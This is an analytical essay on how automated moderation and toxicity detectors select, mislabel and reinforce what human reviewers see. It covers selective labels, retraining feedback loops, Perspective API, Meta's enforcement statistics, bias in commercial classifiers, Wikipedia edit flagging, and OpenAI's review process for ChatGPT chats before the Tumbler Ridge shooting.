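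To counter evasion, a site could treat coded wording itself as a cue and raise the score of any post that contains it. That would catch some people who are hiding abuse, but also people who adopted the code because an earlier version of the detector had blocked their harmless posts.

The Georgia Tech researchers proposed that Instagram instead let people search for the tags and put links to help organisations on the results page. People would have less reason to invent new tags, and those in trouble would be easier to reach. This makes sense for a site trying to help the person posting, but it would do little for someone receiving threats.

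## How detectors learn from the conversations they selected

As people invent new slang and spellings, a site has to retrain its toxicity detector from time to time. This requires new examples of harmful and harmless conversations, and the cheapest source is the site's own moderators, who already label conversations as part of their job. But they mostly label conversations the current detector selected, so its mistakes can carry over into the next version.

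### Labels exist only for what somebody checked

Researchers use the term "selective labels" for correct answers that are known only for the cases someone chose to examine. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail. A judge can find out whether a defendant would miss a court date only by releasing them, so nobody learns what the jailed defendants would have done.

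D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same difficulty at a company that made small loans. If a program rejected an applicant whom the loan officers had approved, D'Amour could look up whether that person had repaid, but if it approved someone the officers had turned down, there was no loan to look up. A site has this problem when it compares a new detector with its old one. If the new detector skips a thread that the old one flagged, a moderator's label shows which was right. If the new detector flags a thread that the old one skipped, there is usually no label, although these are the threads where a better detector would catch what the old one missed.

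Medical testing is a closer match to moderation, because the disease is there whether or not a doctor looks for it. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) studied 54,746 younger women in Britain. About 51% had a mammogram within ten years, and 3% of those women were diagnosed with breast cancer. The cancer rate among the other 49% can't be determined from the test results alone, since in principle they could all have cancer or all be healthy. But an outside estimate that 2% of the whole group would develop breast cancer implies a rate of about 1% among the untested women. Few sites have a comparable estimate of how many of their conversations are harmful.

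### One round of scoring, reading and retraining

Suppose a forum has 10,000 threads, of which 100 are harmful. In 60 of the harmful threads, people insult each other openly. In the other 40, the hostility is quiet, as when someone politely wears an opponent down. A detector scores every thread and flags 200, including 54 of the openly insulting threads and 6 of the quiet ones. Moderators read all 200 and label 60 harmful and 140 harmless. The forum then trains the next detector on those labels.

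Quiet hostility makes up 40% of the harmful threads on the forum but only 10% of the harmful examples in the training data, so the new detector will have little opportunity to learn to recognize it.

The site would make this worse if it also counted the 9,800 unread threads as harmless, as the ChangeMyView dataset does with hostile threads that no moderator noticed. The training data would then contain 6 quiet threads labelled harmful and 34 labelled harmless. The new detector would learn that quiet hostility is usually harmless and would probably flag even fewer of these threads next time.

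The site's own figures would not show any of this. The detector's true recall is 60%, but it had flagged every harmful thread that moderators labelled, so a test on those labels would give a recall of 100%. Precision is less of a problem, because moderators read everything the detector flagged. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) therefore had to use separate samples. The researchers checked 1,000 posts that the social network's moderation service had labelled to measure precision, but they needed a random sample of all posts to measure recall.

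User reports can reveal some of what the detector missed. If users report 10 of the 40 missed threads and moderators confirm them, the site knows of 70 harmful threads, and measured recall falls to 60/70, or 86%. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, explains that confirmed reports can't be used to estimate how much the detector missed, because people don't report a representative sample. They do give a minimum for the number missed, as long as the moderators were right to confirm them. The 86% is therefore an upper limit on recall, and the true figure could be far below it.

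Feedback on the detector's labels is also biased. *Civil Society in the Loop* (2025) describes a tool for monitoring the messaging app Telegram, in which users can mark a displayed label as right or wrong. The developers use this feedback both to improve the classifier and to test it. But the paper notes that people are more likely to respond when they disagree with a label, and suggests also asking them to rate a full sample of posts.

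### Two forums with the same amount of trouble

Over many rounds, a small difference in past labels can become a large difference in attention. Suppose 5% of threads are harmful on both Forum A and Forum B, but moderators have labelled 60 harmful threads on A and 40 on B. They can read 100 threads a day, and the site picks all of them from the forum with more labels. They will find about 5 harmful threads a day on A and none on B, where nobody is looking. After ten days the counts are about 110 and 40, and A seems to have almost three times as many harmful threads as B.

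Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed this kind of loop in software that tells police where to patrol. Their basic model has one officer and two areas. Each day the software sends the officer to one area, chosen at random with probability proportional to the number of crimes police have already recorded there. The officer finds crime there at the true rate, and nobody records any in the other area.

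This is milder than sending everyone to the leader. The table shows the average result of several rules for the two forums.

| How the site shares 100 daily reviews | Labels on A and B after 10 days | A's share after 10 days | A's share after 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the forum with more labels | 110 and 40 | 73% | 99% |
| In proportion to past labels | 90 and 60 | 60% | 60% |
| In proportion, with Ensign's correction | 72 and 52 | 58% | 50% |
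| Half to each forum | 85 and 65 | 57% | 50% |

Sharing reviews in proportion stops the gap from widening on average but never closes it. Forum A gets 60% of the reviews, so it produces 60% of the new labels, which seem to confirm that it should get 60% of the reviews.

Chance also affects A's long-run share. If the site picks one thread at a time in this way, that share is a random draw from a Beta(60, 40) distribution, which averages 60% and usually falls between about 50% and 70%. If the forums had started with only 6 and 4 labels, A's share could easily end up anywhere from 30% to 86%. Early luck therefore affects a detector most when it is new and has few labels.

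The outcome is more extreme when the true rates differ. Ensign and colleagues prove that if one area has a crime rate of 10% and the other 11%, the second area eventually gets all the patrols. But if two forums had those rates and started with 50 labels each, the forum with the higher rate would need more than a trillion labels, on average, before it got 90% of the reviews. If the rates were 5% and 10%, it would reach 90% after about 48,000 reviews, or 16 months at 100 a day. Its fair share, in proportion to the rates, would be 67%.

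Discarding old records can speed this up. Ensign and colleagues simulated patrol software using data from Oakland, California, and discarded 1% of past records each round. One area started with 609 recorded incidents and another with 7, although their estimated rates of drug use differed by a factor of only about 1.6. The software eventually sent every patrol to the first area, although its proportionate share was 61%.

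Reports from residents weaken the loop, because people can report a crime where there are no police. User reports could do the same for a forum. If the detector's finds and user reports had equal weight in the example with rates of 5% and 10%, the busier forum's share would settle at about 73%, much closer to the fair 67%. But this assumes that people report harm at its true rate everywhere, which would not be true during organised reporting campaigns.

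The paper's correction discards some of the incidents that police find. If one of two areas gets 90% of the patrols, the software ignores 90% of the incidents discovered there and 10% of those discovered in the other area. Suppose moderators read 900 threads on Forum A and 100 on Forum B, and find 45 harmful threads on A and 5 on B. After the discards, each forum contributes 4.5 labels on average, which reflects their equal rates of harmful threads. Giving each label less weight where people looked more often has a similar effect.

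This correction doesn't work if a site sends every review to the leading forum. It would discard all the labels from Forum A, and there would still be none from Forum B. Every forum must have some chance of a review, which is one reason to read a few threads at random.

The model also leaves out harmless labels, which most detectors learn from. If moderators read 100 threads on Forum A and label about 95 of them harmless, a detector that learns from all the labels can estimate that 5% of threads are harmful, however many harmful threads it has seen. An overestimate therefore tends to be corrected, because it leads moderators to review more threads and find little harm, but an underestimate can last much longer because a low score leads them to review fewer. In practice, the neglected "forum" might be a type of wording, such as the quiet hostility in the earlier example. A real detector may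 also apply what it learned on one forum to similar language on another, which would weaken the feedback loop.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

With selective labels, some outcomes are missing. A forecasting model can also change outcomes, because moderators may calm a thread down after a warning. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A warning to a moderator, by contrast, usually makes the predicted fight less likely.

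Suppose 40% of a certain kind of thread would derail if nobody stepped in. Suppose also that moderators step in more often when the score is higher, so that a score of 0.4 leads them to calm 40% of these threads, and that they always succeed. If the model gives each thread the score *s*, the share that derails is

0.4 × (1 − *s*)

If a model starts with the correct forecast of 40%, only 24% of the threads will derail. After retraining, it will predict 24%, so moderators will step in less and 30.4% will derail. The next versions will predict about 30%, 28% and 29%, and the forecast will settle at 28.6%. Retraining then changes nothing, because 28.6% of threads do derail. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

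Repeated retraining provably reaches a stable model if small changes to the model have only small effects on the data and its measure of error has a suitable bowl-like shape. Without those conditions, retraining may never settle, and a threshold for stepping in can easily cause this. For example, if moderators calm every thread with a forecast of at least 30% and ignore the rest, then they step in on threads with a 40% forecast and none derail. The retrained model predicts 0% for such threads, nobody steps in, and 40% derail again. The forecasts alternate between 40% and 0% for as long as the site keeps retraining this way. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, describes methods that retrain more gradually or combine several earlier rounds.

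A stable model can still be a poor one. The stable model in the example accurately predicts what happens under its own influence, but it would badly underestimate the danger if the moderators were away. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that a stable model can be far from the best one available even when judged only by prediction error. The theory also assumes that the same model always has the same effect on people, which is unlikely to hold for long on a forum where members learn and moderators come and go.

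### Datasets that a detector helped to choose

Researchers who study derailment face a version of the selection problem before they train anything. For *Conversations Gone Awry*, Zhang and colleagues started with about 50 million Wikipedia conversations. Only about 1% of Wikipedia comments are antisocial, so finding attacks by reading at random would have taken far too long, and they used Perspective API to pick candidates. A conversation could count as derailed only if a later comment scored at least 0.6 and every comment before it scored below 0.4, and as civil only if all its comments scored below 0.4.

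Crowdworkers then checked the candidates, and all three readers agreed on a personal attack in only 14% of the supposedly derailed conversations. This check removed many false alarms, but it couldn't recover an attack that Perspective had scored at 0.3. Crowdworkers also checked the supposedly civil conversations, and the researchers discarded only 1% of them. But there are so many low-scoring conversations that 1% of them could contain a substantial share of all attacks. A conversation would also have stayed in the civil set if only two of the three readers noticed an attack.

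A model trained on this dataset therefore learns to forecast the kind of attack that Perspective detects. Training on Wikipedia comments probably helped Perspective detect attacks, but it may still have missed the politely worded ones that moderators most need help finding.

The GitHub data went through a different filter. Of the 159 derailed threads that Imran and colleagues used in *Toxicity Ahead*, 142 came from a collection of 404 threads that project maintainers had locked as too heated, off-topic or spam. Other researchers had already marked the uncivil comments in these threads. GPT-4o classified some of those comments as toxic, and two of the paper's authors checked the ones it selected. Like Zhang and colleagues' crowdworkers, they could remove false alarms, but a toxic comment that GPT-4o missed would have been left out of the data.

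The locks determined which toxic threads got into the dataset. Imran and colleagues argue that the locks aren't a concern, and they are right that a lock can't have affected how people wrote beforehand, since a maintainer locks a thread after it has turned toxic. While looking for harmless threads to compare, the team checked 230 others posted around the same time in the same projects, and 23 were toxic. Maintainers may be more likely to lock a loud quarrel than a sour exchange that fizzles out. The team also tested its model on an older collection, but that came from locked or flagged discussions too, so the test can't show how well the model forecasts toxicity that nobody acted on.

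### Perspective as a measuring tool

Perspective influenced much more than one dataset. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 compared it with other detectors, 50 used it to measure toxicity in online discussion, 29 used it to filter training data for language models, and 61 used it to evaluate language models. The other 18 critiqued it.

A measuring tool should give the same text the same score each time, but Jigsaw retrained Perspective without giving researchers version numbers to cite. Retraining helps a detector keep up with new slang, but it could also change scores substantially. Hartmann and colleagues cite a team that rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection of sentence beginnings for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%.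 Rescoring also changed the order of 37 language models in a toxicity ranking. If a forum's scores had shifted as much, a moderator using a fixed threshold could have seen the queue halve overnight without any change in people's behaviour.

It was also unclear what the scores measured. Jigsaw's public definition of a toxic comment requires it to be both rude and likely to make someone leave the discussion. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the people who labelled the training data were told to accept either one. A rude joke that everyone enjoyed could therefore be labelled toxic without meeting the public definition.

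Hartmann and colleagues' most serious objection is that researchers used the toxicity detector Perspective at several stages of the same process. Some used its scores as training labels for new detectors, then tested those detectors against Perspective. Developers also used it to filter a language model's training data and then to grade the finished model. If Perspective wrongly treats a harmless phrase as toxic, the filter removes the phrase, the model rarely writes it, and the grade improves. They conclude that a tool should be independent of whatever it evaluates.

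They acknowledge that their account of this self-reinforcing loop rests on qualitative evidence and a survey of papers, and they haven't measured how much error the loop added. Some researchers also used evidence from outside the loop. Welbl and colleagues, for example, asked human raters to check the scores. Perspective's faults are unusually well documented partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, so its closed competitors may be no better.

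### Little direct evidence from live moderation

As of 2026, no study seems to have followed a working moderation system through several rounds of retraining and measured a runaway feedback loop. There is good evidence that a flag changes the label a conversation or edit receives, which is one part of such a loop.

*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) studied a Wikipedia tool that puts coloured flags on edits likely to damage an article. The study compared edits that scored just below a threshold for flagging with edits of nearly identical quality that scored just above it. At the lowest threshold, a flag raised an edit's chance of being undone by another editor from about 6% to 17%. At the middle threshold, it raised the chance from about 25% to 47%.

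If somebody used those decisions as training labels, flagged edits would look two or three times as bad as almost identical unflagged ones. Among edits by people without an account, flags slightly reduced the share of reversals that a third editor then overturned, so many of the extra reversals may have undone damage that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. But the labels would still reflect where the detector had directed editors' attention.

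In this case, the model behind the flags had learned mainly from edits that volunteers labelled separately, so the loop was not closed. Other systems learn from reversals. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (2023) presents a model that predicts whether somebody will undo an edit. It suggests that patrollers use the model's scores to decide what to review first. In *Debiasing Vandalism Detection Models at Wikidata* (2019), Heindorf, Scholten and colleagues warn that biases in such an arrangement "may accumulate in a vicious cycle". They checked 1,103 harmless edits to Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, and found that reviewers had wrongly undone 145, most of them made by anonymous users. The labels therefore contain systematic errors, but the study didn't measure whether retraining made them worse.

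Some companies run live systems that learn from the results of their own moderation. *VLM as Policy* (2025) describes a model that moderates videos on Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, and keeps adjusting to user feedback. A lower rate of user reports counts as better moderation. These reports give the model information about harm it missed, which a system trained only on its own flags would lack. But the model could also lower the report rate by removing harmless videos that an organised group dislikes.

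Feedback can also be one-sided in the opposite way, covering only false alarms. In a discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikipedia's developers plan their work, one proposal would let administrators click a button beside an edit that a program called Automoderator had wrongly undone. Retraining data from those clicks would not include damaging edits that the program had left in place.

*Case as Judge* (2026) describes a more careful arrangement. Its system decides new cases by comparing them with a library of old ones, and it can add its own past decisions to that library. Human moderators first check a sample from each batch, and at least 95% of the labels must match their judgement. This should stop a badly mislabelled batch, but overall agreement is a weak test when harm is rare. If 1% of the cases in a batch were harmful, a system that labelled every case harmless would agree with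 the moderators 99% of the time and pass.

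## How tuning a detector moves attention between groups and harms

Recall, like overall agreement, gives every case the same weight, so a harmful conversation counts once whether somebody called a stranger an idiot or threatened to come to their house. A team that tunes its toxicity detector to raise recall is therefore deciding, perhaps without noticing, which kinds of harm its moderators will see.

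### Insults, threats and the choice of a measure

Suppose a site has 1,000 conversations with a mild insult and 50 with a severe threat, and its team must choose between two detectors.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild insults found (of 1,000) | 900 | 600 |
| Severe threats found (of 50) | 10 | 45 |
| Recall if every conversation counts equally | 87% | 61% |
| Recall if a threat counts as 50 insults | 40% | 81% |

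Detector A has much higher plain recall than Detector B, although it misses four out of five threats. If a threat counts 50 times as much as an insult, the site has 3,500 points of harm, with 1,000 from insults and 2,500 from threats. Detector A finds 1,400 of those points and Detector B finds 2,850.

The number 50 is a moral judgement that nobody can work out from the data. But the team doesn't have to agree on an exact number. Detector B finds 35 more threats and 300 fewer insults, so it is the better choice if a threat counts for more than 300/35, or about 8.6, insults. People who would set the weight at 20 or at 200 would all choose Detector B.

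The site can also order its review queue by multiplying the chance of each harm by its weight. A thread with a 90% chance of containing a mild insult gets 0.9 points, while a thread with a 5% chance of containing a severe threat gets 2.5 and goes first. Moderators will then open about 20 threads like the second one for every threat they find. That is a good use of their time if the weight is right, but a manager who judges the detector by its precision will think it is performing badly.

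A toxicity score can't supply the weights, because it doesn't measure how much harm a text does. Weighted recall is also easily skewed when severe cases are rare. In this example, each threat found adds 1.4 percentage points, as much as 50 insults do, so a few mislabelled threats could reverse the result of a closer comparison.

### Facebook's 80% and the worst posts

In 2019, Facebook said that its software proactively caught more than 80% of hate speech. This figure was almost certainly the proactive rate, which the *Community Standards Enforcement Report* from Meta, Facebook's parent company, defines as the share of the rule-breaking content it acted on that it found before users reported it. That rate leaves out hate speech that the company never acted on, so it doesn't measure recall.

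Suppose people write 10,000 hateful posts and the company removes 1,000 of them, 800 that its software found and 200 that users reported. The proactive rate is 80%, but the software has found only 8% of the hate speech. If moderators had wrongly rejected half of the 200 user reports, the rate would have been 89%, and another 100 hateful posts would have stayed up.

The proactive rate also counts a mild post the same as a vicious one. The Washington Post obtained internal documents about the consequences, and the Press Herald carried its report. According to a document from April 2020, roughly 90% of the hate speech subject to removal was statements of contempt, inferiority or disgust about White people and men, though the period covered is unclear. Yet in 2019, 55% of the content that users reported as most harmful attacked Black people, Muslims, Jews or LGBTQ people.

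These two percentages aren't directly comparable, because one describes removals and the other describes the worst of what users reported. Remarks such as "men are pigs" may be very common. Facebook's researchers thought that was part of the problem, since the software concentrated on frequent, milder remarks and missed rarer, more harmful ones. They also blamed the company's "race-blind" rules, which didn't distinguish between the targets of hate speech. The company had also decided not to let the software delete many slurs automatically, because it was hard to tell when people were using them positively within their own community.

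To find out which posts did the most harm, the researchers showed 75 examples of hate speech to more than 10,000 Facebook users. Of the ten that users rated worst, five attacked Black people and two attacked LGBTQ people. The other three were violent comments about women, Mexicans and White people. The researchers expected objections from the company's leaders, so they also sought out White conservatives in Southern states, who largely agreed about which posts were worst.

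In December 2019, after two years of work, the team was ready to propose an overhaul called Project WoW, short for "worst of the worst". The software would automatically remove hate speech only if it attacked Black people, Jews, Muslims, LGBTQ people or people of mixed race. It would still delete direct threats of violence against anyone, and moderators would still review whatever users reported. The researchers hoped to add other vulnerable groups once they had retrained the software.

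Joel Kaplan, Facebook's head of global public policy, and other leaders rejected the most substantial changes in February 2020. They felt the plan protected too few groups, since the software would have stopped automatically deleting hateful comments about Mexicans or women. A document prepared for Kaplan also warned that some "conservative partners" might object because they regarded hatred of trans people as an expression of opinion. The Post's sources for the internal debate were anonymous, so it is hard to tell how much each concern mattered.

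Facebook's leaders did agree to stop automatically removing attacks on White people, men and Americans. The Independent reported that the software had previously given "white people are stupid" the same numerical rating as antisemitic or racist slurs. After the change, Facebook still classed attacks on these three groups as hate speech, but treated them as "low-sensitivity" and deleted about 10,000 fewer posts a day.

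Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, said that the project had helped the company understand what its technology was missing. He defended adopting only parts of it by saying that the full plan would have led to fewer automatic removals of content such as statements that women are inferior or expressions of contempt for multiracial people. The example about women fits the Post's account of the plan, but the one about multiracial people doesn't, because they were one of the five groups on the researchers' list. Stone also said that Facebook had reduced hate speech to 0.03% of content.

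The leaders had a reasonable objection to the full plan, which gave some groups a weight of zero for automatic removal. A vicious post about Mexicans would have stayed up until someone reported it, unless it contained a direct threat. Weighting each post by its severity, whoever it attacked, would have avoided this, but only if the software could judge severity well.

The part they adopted helps only if the company uses the effort it saves to find worse posts. Suppose the site with Detector A stopped looking for 300 of the insults it used to find and still found only 10 threats. Threats would make up a larger share of its removals, but weighted recall would fall from 40% to 31%. Facebook said it had focused its technology on the most serious hate speech. Nathan Matias, a communication researcher at Cornell University, told The Independent that the company's figures had been too vague to interpret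 clearly.

### Meta's move towards severe violations

Meta made a much broader change in January 2025, when it decided to keep searching for illegal content and high-severity violations but rely more on user reports for less severe ones. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and 10–20% of these removals may have been mistakes. Meta turned off automated systems that made too many errors, raised the thresholds of others, and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal.

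By the end of March 2025, Meta had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States. It also took action on less content in a range of policy areas, and found a smaller share of that content before users did. On Facebook, the prevalence of bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its efforts to make fewer mistakes. As Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* points out, even small increases can be noticeable on a site with billions of posts a day.

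Meta then began to publish its precision, the share of its removals that were correct. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026 it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

These figures are useful to anybody who worries about wrongful removals, but, as Social Media Today argued, a company that removes far less will make fewer mistakes. The outlet also reported that Meta's proactive detection of bullying had dropped by 20% in 2025. Meta said that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. That is a weak test because Meta had removed less than 1% of content in total, so the figure would have stayed below 1% even if every removal had been wrong.

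Prevalence is a better check on what a company misses, because reviewers estimate it by labelling samples of content, but it depends on how they label them. Meta's estimate for bullying on Facebook rose again in the third quarter of 2025, and the company said this was largely because it had changed how it trained reviewers and organised their work. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta announced that AI would help to measure prevalence. If similar AI also removes the content, this carries the same risk as using Perspective both to filter a language model's training data and to grade the model.

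Engadget notes that Meta had also rewritten its hate speech rules to allow some posts that target immigrants and LGBTQ people. The prevalence of "hateful conduct" under the new rules could therefore stay steady even if more posts broke the old ones.

In June 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, published a study of Facebook comments addressed to 100 members of Congress. It found that violent threats had quadrupled between the six months before Meta reduced its content moderation and the six months after. But Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that the total number of comments in the sample also grew, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, so the number of threats per comment rose to only about 1.6 times its earlier level.

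| | Six months before | Six months after | Growth in number | Growth per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2 times | 1.7 times |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | about 30,000 | 4.3 times | 1.7 times |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5 times | None |

The fourfold increase is what matters to a politician who receives the threats, but the growth per comment is a fairer way to judge the change in moderation. Even that may exaggerate the change's effect. Meta had also started to recommend more political content, which could have brought angrier people into these discussions. Language models classified the comments with an accuracy of about 79%, and errors matter a lot for something as rare as one comment in a thousand.

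Still, the increase in threats per comment is worrying, because threats of violence are what a system focused on severe harm should catch first. Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen After Meta Cuts Back* lists violence and incitement, hateful conduct, and bullying as the three areas where Meta reduced its proactive enforcement. Meta replied that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025", according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). That may be true of the whole site even if politicians received more abuse, and the reply doesn't address threats, which come under a different policy.

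User reports did not make up for the drop in automatic removals. According to Ynetnews, automatic removals fell from 35 million to 17.2 million between the two periods, while user reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million. The reports didn't need to replace all of the missing removals, since some would have been mistakes. But reports help only if the company acts on them. According to Israel National News, the Anti-Defamation League, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, tested Instagram in early 2026 by reporting 253 items that it considered violations. Instagram removed 7% of them.

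### Identity terms and dialect

A detector can also shift attention between groups when nobody has chosen to weight them differently. In 2019, Maarten Sap and other researchers found that surface features of African-American English were more strongly associated with hate speech than those of what they called White-aligned English. A detector that learns this association will send moderators to Black users' conversations more often, even when nobody in them is being hateful.

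In a larger audit, *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested whether commercial services had solved such problems. Between March and August 2024, they sent more than five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective. They used four existing datasets, each with about equal amounts of hateful and harmless text. The table covers two of these, ToxiGen and HateXplain. ToxiGen is partly machine-written, and its hate is mostly implicit. HateXplain consists of short texts written by people, with more explicit hate.

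| Service | Hateful texts missed, ToxiGen | Harmless texts flagged, ToxiGen | Hateful texts missed, HateXplain | Harmless texts flagged, HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 52% | 7% | 20% | 44% |
| Google | 36% | 39% | 4% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 64% | 16% | 10% | 61% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 6% | 9% | 41% |
| Perspective | 75% | 1% | 21% | 42% |

OpenAI's 33% may be an error, because its overall accuracy on ToxiGen in the audit implies that it missed about 54%. Either way, every service missed at least a third of the hateful texts in ToxiGen and flagged at least two-fifths of the harmless ones in HateXplain.

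Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful texts in ToxiGen partly because of where the threshold was set. Given a random hateful text and a random harmless one from that dataset, Perspective scores the hateful one higher about 83% of the time. So it would be much more useful for ranking a review queue than for deciding what to block.

Moving the threshold wouldn't fix errors that depend on which group a text mentions. ToxiGen had 200 hateful and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people, and Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones. Moderators who relied on these flags would read nearly every text about Jewish people, and the flags would hardly help them find the antisemitism.

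To isolate the effect of identity words, Hartmann and colleagues replaced a term for a minority with one for the corresponding majority and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. Terms for LGBTQ people raised scores in every service and sample. The word "gay" added an average of 0.24, enough to take a comment from 0.6 past a threshold of 0.8. But in most cases, terms for Latino people scored slightly lower than the term for White people.

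The services probably learned this from their training data, like the detectors that Xu and colleagues examined. In HateXplain, for example, 85% of the sentences containing the neutral minority terms from the test were labeled as hate speech.

Hartmann and colleagues also read a sample of 928 harmless texts that the services had flagged. Neutral sentences that mentioned a group accounted for 15–27% of the false alarms from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but only 6% of Perspective's. Dialect accounted for between 1% and 7%, depending on the service. This share also depends on how many texts in the datasets were in dialect, so a low share doesn't mean that a service handles dialect well.

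Because the services relied on identity words, they also missed hate that didn't use those words. Among 1,086 hateful texts they missed, between 8% and 15% referred to the target group by another name, and implicit hate accounted for another 19% to 28%. The same group can therefore suffer from both errors. For example, moderators can read too many harmless conversations about gay people, as happened with supportive messages on Twitch, and still miss some coded attacks on them.

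These results are more than two years old, and the providers may have changed their services since. The audit also treated the datasets' labels as correct, although its own readers judged that between 2% and 13% of the supposed false alarms were hateful.

### When flags correct human bias

A biased detector may still be fairer than moderators working without one. The best evidence comes from the study of flagged Wikipedia edits by TeBlunthuis and colleagues. People who patrol Wikipedia for damage look through a list of recent edits, which shows a username for editors with accounts and an IP address for those without. One guide advises patrollers to "consider the source". This shortcut is sensible because unregistered editors do cause more damage on average, but it can lead patrollers to undo good edits by these editors and overlook bad ones by people with accounts.

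To find out whether flags change this, the study compared similar edits that scored within 0.03 above or below a threshold, a method known as regression discontinuity. It made the comparison separately for registered and unregistered editors, using edits from 23 language editions of Wikipedia.

| | Undone without a flag | Undone with a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest threshold, unregistered editors | 13.5% | 19.2% |
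| Lowest threshold, registered editors | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Middle threshold, unregistered editors | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Middle threshold, registered editors | 15.5% | 44.5% |

Without flags, patrollers were two to three times as likely to undo an edit by an unregistered editor as a similarly scored edit by a registered one. At the middle threshold, flags narrowed the gap from 18 percentage points to about 6, probably by prompting patrollers to examine edits they would otherwise have let pass because the author had an account.

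The model behind the flags was biased against unregistered editors, but it still made patrollers' decisions more even, apparently because patrollers had relied so heavily on whether an editor had an account. The volunteers who labelled the model's training data couldn't see who had made each edit, which probably helped. An audit of the model alone would have found its bias but not the improvement in patrollers' decisions.

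The gap narrowed because patrollers became stricter with registered editors. Flags made patrollers more likely to undo unregistered editors' work too. This could be fair if the additional edits they undid deserved it, and their reversals of unregistered editors' work were overturned slightly less often, which suggests they did. But some of the editors affected were probably well-meaning newcomers, who are less likely to keep contributing after a sanction.

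The improvement also didn't extend to every comparison. At the highest threshold, flags affected unregistered editors somewhat more than registered ones, but this result is less reliable because bots on some editions automatically undo edits with such high scores. TeBlunthuis and colleagues also compared registered editors with and without a user page, which is a sign of an established editor. At the lowest threshold, flags widened the gap between these groups, raising the chance of a reversal from 4.0% to 7.4% for editors with a user page and from 5.6% to 18.1% for those without one. Patrollers may not have been especially suspicious of editors without user pages to begin with. If so, there was little human bias to correct, and the model's own bias against these editors could have had more influence.

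## Which chats with AI assistants reach a human reviewer

If the company's software doesn't select a private chat with an AI assistant for review, probably nobody but the user will ever read it. Wikipedia edits are public, so a reader may still notice damage that the software doesn't flag.

Companies also look for something different in these chats, mainly danger to a person. Rudeness to a chatbot hardly matters, and people can describe a plan to hurt someone in polite sentences.

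### From an automated flag to the police

OpenAI's process for ChatGPT, as described in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), has up to four steps:

1. Software scans what users write and how they behave. It includes classifiers, which sort text into categories, as well as blocklists and reasoning models.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged chat in context, including the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on.
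3. If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI closes the account and any others the person has. The user can appeal.
4. Cases that suggest serious real-world harm get a longer investigation. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

OpenAI says that a message may look harmless by itself but worrying as part of a long conversation. CRAFT scores whole threads for the same reason. In rare cases, OpenAI can alert a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's if the teenager's chats show signs of acute distress.

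Very few of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users are about to attack anyone, so even an accurate classifier will mostly flag harmless chats. Many of these will presumably be fiction, questions about the news, or venting.

Companies also struggle to learn from their mistakes. Without reports from other users, a company may discover that it missed a dangerous user only after that person has hurt somebody and investigators have found the account. Correct warnings are also hard to recognise, because when police visit someone and no attack follows, they may have prevented one or frightened a person who was writing a story.

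### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Six of them, five students and an education assistant, died at the local secondary school. The attack also wounded 27 people, according to the B.C. government (2026).

OpenAI had banned the shooter from ChatGPT eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

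Other details come from journalists' sources. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises a later Journal report, adds that some employees wanted to alert the police but the company's leaders decided against it.

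A more sensitive detector would have made no difference with this account, because the software had already flagged it and people had read the chats before OpenAI decided not to call the police. It is hard to say how clear the warning was, because the chats aren't public. OpenAI gave them to the police after the shooting, but British Columbia's attorney general said the company had refused to show them to provincial officials.

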